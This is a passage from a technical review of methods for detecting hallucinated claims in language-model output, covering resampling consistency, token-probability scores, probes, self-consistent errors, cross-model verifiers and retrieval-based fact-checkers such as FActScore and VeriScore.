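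| Treatment of silence | These five resamples | All five silent | All five contradict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 1/3 = 0.33 | No score | 1 |
| Half a disagreement | 2/5 = 0.40 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Full disagreement | 3/5 = 0.60 | 1 | 1 |
| A group of its own, scored by entropy | 1.05 nats | 0 | 0 |

The Prompt variant and the formula of Sawczyn and colleagues both score a resample that doesn't mention the subject as full disagreement. In the Prompt variant, this happens because the question is whether the resample supports the sentence, so the answer is "no".

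The entailment variant instead uses a model that gives probabilities for entailment, contradiction and neither. The program drops "neither" and rescales the other two. If a silent resample gets 2% for entailment, 90% for neither and 8% for contradiction, it counts as 0.08/(0.02 + 0.08) = 0.8 of a disagreement. The result then depends on two small probabilities that may be meaningless. In the Denver example, each of the two silent resamples could contribute anything from 0 to 1, so the claim's score could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6.

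Counting an omission as disagreement penalises true details that a short text can easily leave out. Barack Obama did teach law in Chicago, but if three of five short biographies don't mention it, the claim gets a disagreement score of 0.6. Ignoring omissions can let false claims through, because a model may invent a detail once and never mention the subject again, so that the detail's absence from the other samples is the only warning. The better rule for a given text depends on how often the model leaves out things that are true.

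### Scoring each word from its probability

Comparing every name and date with twenty other texts is laborious, so some detectors use the token probabilities of the answer itself. *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) tests five such scores on HalluEntity, a set of 157 ChatGPT biographies. Earlier research had split these biographies into facts and labeled each fact by checking it against Wikipedia. GPT-4o transferred the labels to 18,785 short units of text, and Yeh and colleagues checked and corrected its work. About 15% of the units were false. The paper calls all of them entities, but many are words such as "is" and "in", which count as correct by default.

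The probabilities come from running seventeen open models on the biographies. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B, with precision and recall at the threshold that gives the highest F1.

| Score | What raises suspicion | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | An improbable token | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Entropy | Many plausible next tokens | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | Likely alternatives that contradict the token | 0.57 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
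| SAR | An improbable token whose removal changes the sentence's meaning | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Focus | An improbable or uncertain keyword, or a link to earlier suspect words | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

A detector that flagged every unit would have a precision of 0.15 and a recall of 1. Claim-conditioned probability never had a higher F1 than that detector. An average biography has 120 units, of which 18 are false. At these rates, Focus would catch about 12 of the 18 and also flag about 19 correct units.

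The choice of score mattered much more than the choice of model. Across all 17 models, the AUROC ranged from 0.74 to 0.79 for Focus and from 0.54 to 0.62 for likelihood, and larger models were rarely much better than smaller ones.

The scores also make different mistakes. Likelihood flags too many words at the start of a sentence and misses errors towards the end, even though the share of false words rises from 9% in the first six words to 36% in the last six. SAR misses many false names, partly because removing one word of a name such as "Santa Cruz" barely changes the sentence. Focus considers only keywords, so it misses many false verbs and adverbs but flags correct names such as "American" and the film title "A Bronx Tale". All five scores did poorly on biographies with few errors, where the best F1 was about 0.2.

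Some of this weakness may arise because one model is scoring another's text. When Manakul and colleagues used LLaMA-30B to score GPT-3's sentences by average token probability, the result was 0.75, barely above the 0.73 for random flagging, while GPT-3's own probabilities reached 0.83. But *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports that in 200 long answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, neither the model's own token probabilities nor entropy reliably predicted whether a claim was correct. A token can be improbable simply because the model could have used another word or mentioned another true detail.

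Yeh and colleagues did not test semantic entropy or similar sampling methods, which don't score individual words. So their results don't show whether resampling would have located the errors better.

### One answer instead of twenty

Resampling takes a lot of computation. To check one biography, SelfCheckGPT's Prompt variant needs twenty extra biographies and compares each sentence of the original with each of them. The biographies in the SelfCheckGPT test average eight sentences, so each check takes about 160 comparisons. *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (2025) instead uses a small probe on the hidden states from a single answer to predict which claims are true. The probes performed about as well as methods that need many samples, with up to 100 times less computation.

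A probe avoids repeated sampling but, unlike SelfCheckGPT, needs labelled claims for training and access to the model's internals. The two approaches perform similarly on average but may catch different errors. A probe may respond to how obscure a subject is, as the probes for invented entities may do, while resampling responds to disagreement between samples.

### Errors that follow earlier errors

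Later claims in a long answer depend on earlier ones, because a model writes each claim with the earlier ones in its input. If it wrongly calls someone a chemist, it may then invent a matching chemistry degree and laboratory. In the single-author preprint *Reliability Scales Inversely* (July 2026), Chakrabarti measured how often one false claim follows another in long answers by Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Claude labelled the claims with access to web search, and no human checked its labels.

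In answers that contained both true and false claims, the 8-billion-parameter model's next claim was false 50% of the time after a false claim and 29% of the time after a true one, a ratio of 1.71. For the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the figures were 80% and 74%, a ratio of 1.08. The ratio rises with model size, and Chakrabarti concludes that errors compound faster in larger models. However, the larger model made fewer errors after both true and false claims.

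Two false claims in a row might also concern the same poorly known part of a subject, without one causing the other. To test for a causal effect, Chakrabarti took passages where a model had made two successive false claims and had it rewrite the text between them. During the rewrite, Chakrabarti used a larger model to reduce the probability of tokens on which the two models' disagreement was unusual. This prevented 21% to 60% of the second false claims, depending on the model and the strength of the intervention.

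The intervention prevented 33% to 39% of the second false claims in the 8-billion-parameter model. The evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest, because every passage was selected for having a false second claim, and a fresh draw would be expected to turn some of those claims true by chance. In this model's mixed answers, about half of all claims that follow a false one are true. A comparison with passages that the model rewrote without the intervention would have separated the intervention's effect from chance.

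Chakrabarti also tested whether semantic entropy flags later errors in a run of false claims as strongly as the first. For each false claim, Chakrabarti used an entailment model to sort 25 resamples by whether they supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither, then computed the entropy of the three groups. Mean entropy was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first in a run. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it fell from 0.26 to 0.17 nats. Across the four models tested, nearly four times as many false claims directly followed another false claim as came first in a run.

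Chakrabarti's explanation is that once the model has written a false claim, it treats the claim as given and continues with confidence. Measurements of next-token entropy support this. Entropy rises at the first false claim, but the rise halves within about one token, while disagreement with a larger model takes three to five tokens to halve.

However, the 25 resamples start from the original prompt, so the model is not committed to the first false claim when it generates them. Silent resamples may better explain the lower entropy. A later claim often elaborates on an earlier invention, and a resample without the invention is unlikely to include the elaboration. If every resample is silent on a claim, its entropy is 0, as in the last row of the Denver table. If one resample supports the claim and 24 are silent, the entropy is 0.17, the same as the mean for later false claims in the 8-billion-parameter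 model. Counting silence as disagreement would give that claim a suspicion score of 0.96.

The experiment also compares false claims only with other false claims. If entropy falls just as much for true claims at the same point in an answer, a detector could separate true claims from false ones as well as before. Chakrabarti does not report the AUROC for true and false claims later in an answer, which is needed to measure this.

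### Where the resampling starts

Suppose a biography begins, "Brenda Johnston trained as a chemist. Her doctoral thesis examined polymers." Both claims are invented. To check the claim about her thesis, a program could sample a whole new biography from the original question, or keep the text up to "Her doctoral thesis examined" and sample only what comes next.

Having the model answer the original question again tests whether it would still call Johnston a chemist. If one new biography calls her a nurse, another a lawyer and a third a teacher, the disagreement shows that the first claim was made up. The new biographies will probably not mention a thesis on polymers, so the score for the second claim depends on how the method treats samples that leave it out.

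When samples start partway through a sentence in the answer, most of them address the claim being checked, because each has to complete the same sentence. If the continuations name polymers, enzymes and catalysts, the thesis topic was evidently a guess. But they all follow text that already calls Johnston a chemist, so they don't test that claim. If the biography continued "She took her degree in", every sample might give "chemistry", and a false claim would have an entropy of 0. Chakrabarti's account of committed text applies most directly to this case. Continuations can also differ when several of them are true, which is one reason semantic entropy scored poorly when Obeso and colleagues applied it inside long answers.

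Asking a separate question about each claim also eliminates most cases in which a sample doesn't address the claim. In Farquhar and colleagues' biography procedure, however, the prompt for each answer includes the biography text so far, so an earlier invented claim can still influence the answer. Even without that text, a question can reintroduce an invented claim through its wording. For example, "What was Brenda Johnston's doctoral thesis about?" presupposes that she wrote one.

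Comparing a claim with both continuations of the same answer and new answers written from the start is more informative than using either alone. If the claim recurs in the continuations but is missing from or contradicted by the new answers, it probably depends on something earlier in the original answer, and that earlier statement is the one to check first. If the model makes the same false claim in both kinds of sample, neither comparison will flag it.

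## What happens when a model repeats the same wrong answer?

Consistency checks work only when a wrong answer changes from one sample to the next. Some wrong answers never change. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call these self-consistent errors. Let r₀ be the answer a model gives at a temperature of zero, and r₁ to rₖ be k answers that a program samples at a higher temperature. Then r₀ is a self-consistent error if it is wrong and

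r₀ ≡ r₁ ≡ … ≡ rₖ

where ≡ means that two answers entail each other. Every other wrong answer is an inconsistent error. Tan and colleagues used 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5. If a model gives Obama's birthplace as Chicago all 16 times, the error is self-consistent. If one of the samples is "Honolulu", the error is inconsistent.

If a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, any detector that uses only disagreement between samples, such as semantic entropy, must give that answer the same score as a unanimous right answer. It cannot flag the error without flagging every unanimous answer.

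### Four kinds of detector

Tan and colleagues tested whether other detectors do better. They gave four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters questions from TriviaQA and from SciQ, a set of science questions. Llama-3.1-70B graded the answers against a reference, and a manual review of 300 grades found only one disagreement.

For each model and question set, the researchers built one test in which all the wrong answers were self-consistent and another in which they were all inconsistent. Both tests had the same number of right and wrong answers, so a probe had as many examples to learn from in one as in the other.

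The four kinds of detector were the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, P(True), semantic entropy and a probe. Semantic entropy used ten samples at a temperature of 0.5. The probe was a small neural network that read the hidden state at the last token. The table gives the range of AUROC across the four models and two question sets, and the average drop between the two tests.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors | Average drop |
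|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 | 0.19 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 | 0.12 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 | 0.42 |
| Probe, trained on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 | 0.14 |
| Probe, trained on the same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 | 0.10 |

### What the selection builds in

The collapse of semantic entropy follows almost entirely from how Tan and colleagues chose the errors. Suppose that every self-consistent error has an entropy of 0, and that a share u of the right answers has an entropy above 0. A wrong answer then never scores higher than a right one, and a tie counts as half a win, so

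AUROC = ½(1 − u)

If 20% of the right answers vary at all, the AUROC is 0.40. So a score below 0.5 only means that some right answers were less consistent than the wrong answers. Two of the eight scores are slightly above 0.5, which can happen if a new set of ten samples includes a different answer.

Answer probability also detects self-consistent errors less well partly because of how they are defined, since an answer that comes up 16 times in a row must be likely. The results for P(True) and the probes are more informative because neither depends on agreement by definition. Kossen and colleagues had already shown that a probe can predict semantic entropy from a hidden state. A probe for wrong answers may therefore usually work partly by detecting signs of uncertainty, which are largely missing from self-consistent errors.

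Even so, the probes scored well above chance, so hidden states contain some other useful information. This information could reflect whether the answer is true, how obscure the subject is, or the type of question, and the experiment did not hold the last two constant. The lower scores on a new question set suggest that some of it was specific to the training questions. Cheang and colleagues' probes did even worse on associated hallucinations. A stricter version of Tan and colleagues' test would compare self-consistent errors only with equally unanimous right answers.

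### How common are these errors?

Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama chat models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors were much less frequent in larger models, while self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. Sampling can therefore expose a smaller share of the errors that larger models make. For example, if a small model makes 300 inconsistent and 100 self-consistent errors, and a larger one makes 100 of each, the share that sampling misses doubles from a quarter to a half.

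The count depends heavily on the number of samples. If each sample has probability p of giving the same wrong answer, all k samples give it with probability pᵏ.

| Probability of the wrong answer in each sample | All 5 agree | All 15 agree | All 100 agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 59% | 21% | Under 0.01% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 46% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 86% | 37% |

Sampling temperature also affects how often a model repeats a wrong answer. Suppose a question has two possible one-token answers, and at a temperature of 1 the model gives the wrong one 80% of the time. Fifteen samples will then all be wrong about 4% of the time. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of the wrong answer rises to 94%, and all fifteen samples are wrong about 40% of the time. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the same model's error about ten times as likely to count as self-consistent.

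Tan and colleagues report counts at only one temperature. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) found that, as expected, more errors had low semantic entropy at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1 in two Mistral models. This effect could partly explain the trend with model size. If larger models put more probability on their top answer, more of their errors will be the same in every sample at 0.5, including some that would vary at 1. Repeating the count at several temperatures would show how much of the trend remains.

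Results from newer models suggest that the problem persists at a temperature of 1. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) drew ten samples per question at that temperature from four models, including GPT-5.4. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous general-knowledge questions, all ten samples had the same meaning for 39% of the questions the models got wrong. On a set of financial summaries, the figure was 99%. For GPT-5.4, the AUROC of semantic entropy was between 0.48 and 0.62 on all seven datasets.

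The 99% figure is probably too high, because Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by how close together a text encoder placed them, without testing for entailment. Two summaries that differ in a single number can be very close. On the same summaries, standard semantic entropy scored 0.49 for GPT-5.4, while a version that used degrees of similarity instead of groups scored 0.75, so the samples must have differed in ways that the grouping hid.

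Token probabilities can help detect some of the errors that semantic entropy misses. A score that combined token uncertainty with how much that uncertainty varied across the ten samples reached an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.81 on GPT-5.4. But when all ten samples gave the same wrong answer, between 21% and 56% of the errors, depending on the dataset, had lower token uncertainty than the typical correct answer.

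### Where repeated errors come from

Tan and colleagues suggest that self-consistent errors may come from common misconceptions in the training text or from biases that later training introduces, but they tested neither explanation. Other researchers have tested some of the likely causes.

TruthfulQA is a set of questions that people often answer wrongly because of a popular false belief. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) measured semantic entropy on it with five samples at a temperature of 0.7. The average entropy was 0.06 for right answers and 0.12 for wrong ones. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.58, while probes reached 0.77 to 0.92. This fits the idea that models learn misconceptions from people and repeat them, but does not prove it, because nobody varied how often the misconceptions appeared in the training text.

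A model might learn a *misleading correlation*, such as one between surname and nationality, because guesses based on it are often right. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) used controlled experiments to study the errors such correlations cause. The errors often came with high confidence, and they persisted in larger models and after training to refuse. Confidence-based detectors and probes both had trouble catching them. This evidence is more direct than the evidence on strong associations between names, because Cheang and colleagues did not create the associations they studied.

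False statements in the training text may also cause a model to repeat the same wrong answer, since a model trained on many copies of the same wrong date is likely to reproduce it. None of these experiments isolates that cause.

Consistency can even be a warning sign when comparing models. In a medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that models which applied concepts more consistently across related prompts were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had confirmed. This held after controlling for the models' benchmark scores. However, the study examined agreement across different prompts, not across samples from one prompt.

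### Certain errors about facts the model knows

A model can also be confidently wrong about something it usually gets right. Simhi and colleagues studied such errors in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, and *HACK* extended the work (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025).

*HACK* tested what models knew by asking them questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, with three worked examples in the prompt. It counted a fact as known if the model's most likely answer and five samples at a temperature of 0.5 all matched the reference answer exactly. Three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters passed this test on about two-thirds of the questions from TriviaQA and a third of those from Natural Questions.

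*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* and *HACK* then ask the known questions again with different prompts. One prompt in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* imitates a child who wants help with a school project. Another contains deliberate typing mistakes and describes two students who only need to pass a test. *HACK* adds more ordinary prompts, such as a request for accurate answers. Under these prompts, the models answered between 4% and 14% of the known questions incorrectly. For example, Mistral-7B correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but placed it in the Pacific when the prompt asked for factual replies.

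Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, its lead over the next most likely token, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that minimised

wrong answers counted as certain + right answers counted as uncertain

using equal numbers of right and wrong answers. In *HACK*, 9% to 43% of the errors on known questions were certain, depending on the model, dataset and measure. These are not shares of all errors. If 8% of known questions go wrong under a new prompt and a quarter of those errors are certain, the problem affects 2% of the questions the model knows.

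*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* gives a similar range, 10% to 40%, but the two papers are not independent evidence. All five people who wrote the earlier paper also worked on *HACK*, which uses the same certainty measures and threshold rule but calls the phenomenon "certainty misalignment" instead of "CHOKE".

In one test of Mistral-7B, an answer counted as "certain" if its first token had a probability of at least 0.5, which is a weaker condition than the word suggests. The model would rarely give an answer just above that threshold in all 15 of 15 samples at a temperature of 1. Chat training raised the probabilities of wrong answers. About 20% of the base model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the chat version's errors had one of at least 0.9.

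Some errors that a model makes with high certainty may not be errors. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* lists six examples of such errors, and at least two look correct. In one, the model gives "species richness" as the term for the number of species in an area, where the reference answer is "biodiversity". In the other, it names Molly Parker as the actress who played the mother in *Lost in Space*. She played the role in the 2018 remake, while the reference names June Lockhart, from the 1960s series. In *HACK*, a manual check of 40 supposed errors found only one that was essentially correct. But a model is likely to be sure of a correct answer that the reference omits, so these grading mistakes are probably concentrated among the high-certainty errors.

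In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues also checked whether their test of knowledge separates questions that really differ. They pushed the model's internal states in the direction that separated right answers from wrong ones. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on TriviaQA questions the test classed as known, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on unknown ones, so the two groups do differ. They then compared ways of stopping a model from giving wrong answers. Methods based on certainty did well overall but poorly on errors made with high certainty. A probe did almost as well on these errors as on others, and including more of them in its training data improved the result slightly.

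These errors overlap only partly with self-consistent errors. A model that has learned a false fact and repeats it under every prompt fails the test of knowledge, so Simhi and colleagues exclude such errors, which may be the most persistent. The errors they do study depend on the prompt's wording, so asking the same question in several ways may expose them. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh and Shokri (2026) found that changing the prompt often changes the answer, with inconsistency above 50% on benchmarks such as Med-HALT, a medical test. Rewording won't expose every error, though. On Natural Questions, errors made with high certainty recurred under a different prompt much more often than randomly chosen errors did.

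### Using a second model

Rewording still relies on the model that made the mistake. Tan and colleagues instead had a second model, the verifier, read the question and the first model's answer. They trained one probe on the first model's hidden state and another on the verifier's, then combined the two scores:

s = (1 − λ)s₁ + λs₂

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, was chosen on separate validation data. The method needs only one pass through the verifier and no extra samples.

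The cross-model probe raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors in every test. When the training and test questions came from the same set, the average gain was 0.06 and scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.93. When they came from different sets, the average gain was 0.08 and scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.88.

Tan and colleagues attribute the improvement to differences between models, which rarely make the same self-consistent errors. There may be another reason, based on the results in the next table for Qwen2.5-7B's answers to SciQ questions. That model's own probe scored 0.825.

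| Verifier | Verifier's probe alone | Both probes | Weight on the verifier (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.813 | 0.836 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.813 | 0.845 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.869 | 0.869 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.85 |

Switching to a verifier from another family adds about 0.01, while using a much larger one adds about 0.03. With Qwen2.5-72B, the best weighting gave the first model's probe no weight. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from a larger model's greater knowledge. In the main experiment, the verifier was always larger than the model it checked, which isn't possible for the strongest model available. The two small verifiers added only 0.01 to 0.02.

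*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) describes a related method that does not need labelled answers. It measures how improbable an answer's tokens are under a second model. Low probability suggests an error, but it could also mean that the second model never learned the fact. Obeso and colleagues' probes seemed to have the same problem with text from larger models.

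### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Tan and colleagues' main evidence that models err independently comes from comparing two models. On the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. The condition is strict, because a single different answer among Llama's samples breaks the match.

*HACK* also reports little overlap. It divides the number of known questions that two models both got wrong by the number that at least one got wrong, and finds values between 0.09 and 0.16. But independent errors would overlap even less. If two models each fail independently on 10% of the questions they both know, the expected ratio is 0.01/0.19, or about 0.05.

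Research on multiple-choice tests appears to contradict the 9.6% figure. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on the other. If they had picked randomly among the wrong options, they would have agreed 33% and 13% of the time.

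The two results measure different things. For a model A and a verifier B,

share of A's errors that B repeats = P(B is wrong | A is wrong) × P(same wrong answer | both are wrong)

Kim and colleagues measured the last factor, while the 9.6% is roughly the whole product. If B is wrong on 20% of the questions that A gets wrong, and gives the same answer as A in half of those cases, it repeats 10% of A's errors. So a verifier that often gives the same wrong answer when both models err can still be useful if it correctly answers many of the questions that the first model gets wrong.

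Kim and colleagues looked at which company made each model, but did not measure shared training data. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, by about 7 percentage points on one leaderboard and 2 on the other. Sharing an architecture added about 8 points on the leaderboard that recorded architecture. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Choosing a verifier from another company therefore helps, but it does not make the errors independent, and the benefit may shrink as models improve.

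Some of this agreement may come from the questions. If one wrong option is especially tempting, models with nothing else in common could all choose it. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used other models' behaviour to estimate how tempting the wrong answers were and corrected for it. Among 38 models on ten benchmarks, shared failure was still above chance. They also measured how similar the sequential patterns in two models' writing were, using how much a compression program saved when it compressed the two models' answers together. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure averaged 0.17 for the most similar pairs and 0.09 for the least similar. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference on its own.

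Three older commercial models also tended to make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters, though that range comes from earlier research.

Shared mistakes also limit the accuracy of a vote among models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

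## Can outside evidence catch false claims that sampling misses?

Retrieval-based checkers compare each claim in an answer with text from outside the model, such as Wikipedia or search results, so they can catch errors that the model repeats in every sample. For example, if a model always gives Obama's birthplace as Chicago, a consistency check will miss the error because the samples agree, but a biography of Obama will give Honolulu. The checker still has to find the right passage and interpret it correctly.

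### One sentence through the pipeline

Suppose a model writes about Barack Obama, "He was born in Chicago and later taught law there." A typical checker takes four steps:

1. A language model splits the sentence into claims: "He was born in Chicago" and "He taught law there."
2. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone: "Barack Obama was born in Chicago" and "Barack Obama taught law in Chicago."
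3. A search program retrieves passages that may bear on each claim.
4. Another language model, the judge, reads the claim with its passages and decides whether they support it.

Checking that Obama and Chicago both exist would not catch the false claim that Obama was born in Chicago. Neither would finding both names on the same page, because any full biography of Obama mentions Chicago many times. Ranking passages by the words they share with the claim can make this worse by favoring a passage about his move to Chicago over one about his birth in Honolulu.

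A better query asks for the attribute without naming the disputed city, such as "Where was Barack Obama born?" The passage needed to check the claim states his birthplace, as in "Obama was born in Honolulu, Hawaii." It doesn't mention Chicago, so the judge still has to infer that a person born in Honolulu was not born in Chicago.

### FActScore, SAFE and a two-level successor

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) scores a text by the share of its claims that a chosen source supports. If Wikipedia supports 24 of the 30 claims in a biography, the score is 80%. Human annotators applied this measure to biographies written by InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, which uses a search engine. All three systems are now long out of date.

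Min and colleagues also automated the check. Their program prompts a judge model with the claim, usually some retrieved Wikipedia passages, and the question "True or False?" The table compares the human scores with the scores produced when ChatGPT was the judge.

| Writer of the biographies | Human annotators | ChatGPT without passages | ChatGPT with passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 42.5% | 82.1% | 47.6% |
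| ChatGPT | 58.3% | 90.1% | 65.1% |
| PerplexityAI | 71.5% | 74.8% | 72.3% |

Without outside evidence, ChatGPT accepted about nine in ten of the claims in biographies it had written. When it was given Wikipedia passages, the share it accepted was much closer to the share people accepted. ChatGPT also greatly overrated the accuracy of InstructGPT's claims, so the problem may be due less to a model repeating its own errors when it checks them than to a general tendency to answer "True".

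The paper's headline error rate of under 2% is the gap between average scores, so true claims marked false cancel out false claims marked true. Labelling claims at random would give ChatGPT a score of 50%, only about 8 points from the human figure, but would be useless for finding the false claims.

In 2024, Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia. It added the rewriting step and a filter for irrelevant claims, and it searches five times per claim by default. *MAD-Fact* (2025) reports that SAFE agreed with crowdsourced annotators 72% of the time and was right in 76 of 100 sampled disagreements.

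*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared both methods with its own, BAFE, which checks each claim against a Wikipedia page and runs a single Google search only if the page doesn't support the claim. Three annotators with full internet access labelled 786 claims from biographies.

| Method | Agreement with annotators | Cost per answer | Minutes per answer |
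|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70% | $0.02 | 0.7 |
| SAFE | 84% | $0.49 | 28.7 |
| BAFE | 89% | $0.07 | 7.2 |

FActScore's agreement was lower mainly because it relied on one page. For example, a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty contained the true claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, which appears on the film's page but not on Flaherty's. Zhao and colleagues think BAFE did better than SAFE because search snippets lack context and extra results distract the judge. The agreement rates pool true and false claims, so they don't show what share of the false claims each method caught.

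### Splitting the answer

Claim splitters rarely misstate the original answer. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two people checked 410 extracted claims and found one that misrepresented the answer and 13 that made no sense without the surrounding text. The splitter had also missed three claims. *VetScore* (2026), a checker for veterinary answers, had problems splitting 11 of 120 text segments, most often changing the meaning slightly. Correcting the splits changed the final scores very little.

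The output is less stable than these figures suggest. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) tested VeriScore, a successor to SAFE designed to extract only checkable claims. Two runs on the same answers produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. Two annotators also agreed that 24 of 300 extracted items were not claims.

Splitting a claim into parts matters most when the claim combines several facts. *CREDENCE* (2026) reports that splitting raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points on FEVER, which has mostly simple claims based on Wikipedia, and by 25.8 points on SciFact, which has complex scientific claims. Without splitting, strong evidence for two parts of a claim can hide evidence against a third. CREDENCE could still miss the false part because it gives the whole claim the majority verdict of its parts, so two true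 parts outvote a false one. A detector avoids this by reporting each part separately.

Splitting a claim into more parts also produces more verdicts that can be wrong. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) finds that splitting helps when each part has its own evidence and a reliable verdict. When the evidence isn't specific to each part or the verdicts are unreliable, splitting can make no difference or reduce accuracy.

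### When no passage supports the claim

Many checkers treat a claim without supporting evidence as false. VeriScore compares each claim with ten web search results and gives true claims without support the same label as false ones. In a test by Amatya and colleagues, two members of the team labeled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

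Suppose VeriScore accepts 60 of the 100 claims in an answer and rejects the other 40. At those rates, about 58 of the accepted claims and 14 of the rejected ones would have support, so the answer should score 72% instead of 60%.

The choice of source also affects which claims count as supported. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points for models that wrote long answers. These articles supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported.

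A missing mention is stronger evidence against some claims than others. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims from PerplexityAI and found that seven were unmentioned rather than directly contradicted. One was that Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*, though neither her page nor the film's mentions the other. Another was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charity. A film's page would probably list a notable role, but a biography can easily omit a donation.

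### Separating the search from the verdict

A wrong verdict can come from a missing passage or from a model that misreads the right one. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) separated these two causes by checking the same 293 claims twice. The claims came from FEVER, its adversarially written successor FEVER 2.0, and AVeriTeC, which pairs real-world claims with evidence from the web. The program first searched a small store of evidence that human annotators had selected, then searched 20.8 million Wikipedia passages or, for AVeriTeC, a large collection of archived web pages. Qwen 3.5, an open model with 9 billion parameters, read up to eight passages per claim and chose between "supported", "refuted", "not enough information" and "conflicting evidence".

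| Claims | Accuracy with selected evidence | Accuracy with the full collection |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 81% | 62% |
| FEVER 2.0 | 74% | 57% |
| AVeriTeC | 65% | 36% |

With the small stores, the search retrieved all the reference evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The final verdict was still wrong on 78 of the 293 claims, and the judge had all the evidence for 56 of those. On AVeriTeC, answering "refuted" every time would have scored 66%.

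Retrieval was harder with the full Wikipedia collection, and the judge did not receive complete evidence for 19 of 128 claims (15%). Yet 101 of the 128 verdicts were correct in each check, perhaps because other passages were sometimes enough.

Nearly all the lost accuracy on Wikipedia came from 65 claims that the annotators had labelled "not enough information". The judge's correct verdicts on these fell from 49 to 14. For many of them, the small store held nothing about the subject, so the judge abstained. When the full collection supplied pages about it, the judge usually declared the claim supported or refuted. A checker that finds Obama and Chicago on one page could likewise mistake related text for evidence.

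The judge also made the opposite mistake. It did not accept a passage calling *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* a science-fiction film as proof that it wasn't a horror film. The annotators accepted it, though a film can be both. In another case, the judge reasoned correctly that a claim about Labor Day was false but gave "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage supported the claim, a safeguard changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

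Larger models did not reliably abstain less often. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models the same passages, and the models' final verdict was "not enough information" on 8% to 38% of the claims that annotators had labelled supported or refuted. The 9-billion-parameter model had the lowest rate. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether the passages contained all the necessary evidence, so some abstentions may have been justified.

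Letting a model plan further searches brought no clear improvement either, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. On the full collections, an agent that chose its own searches made 8 to 11 model calls per claim, compared with about one for a single search. Repeating the single search on the full collections changed 32 verdicts, even though the judge received an identical request for all but one claim.

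### True claims that form a false account

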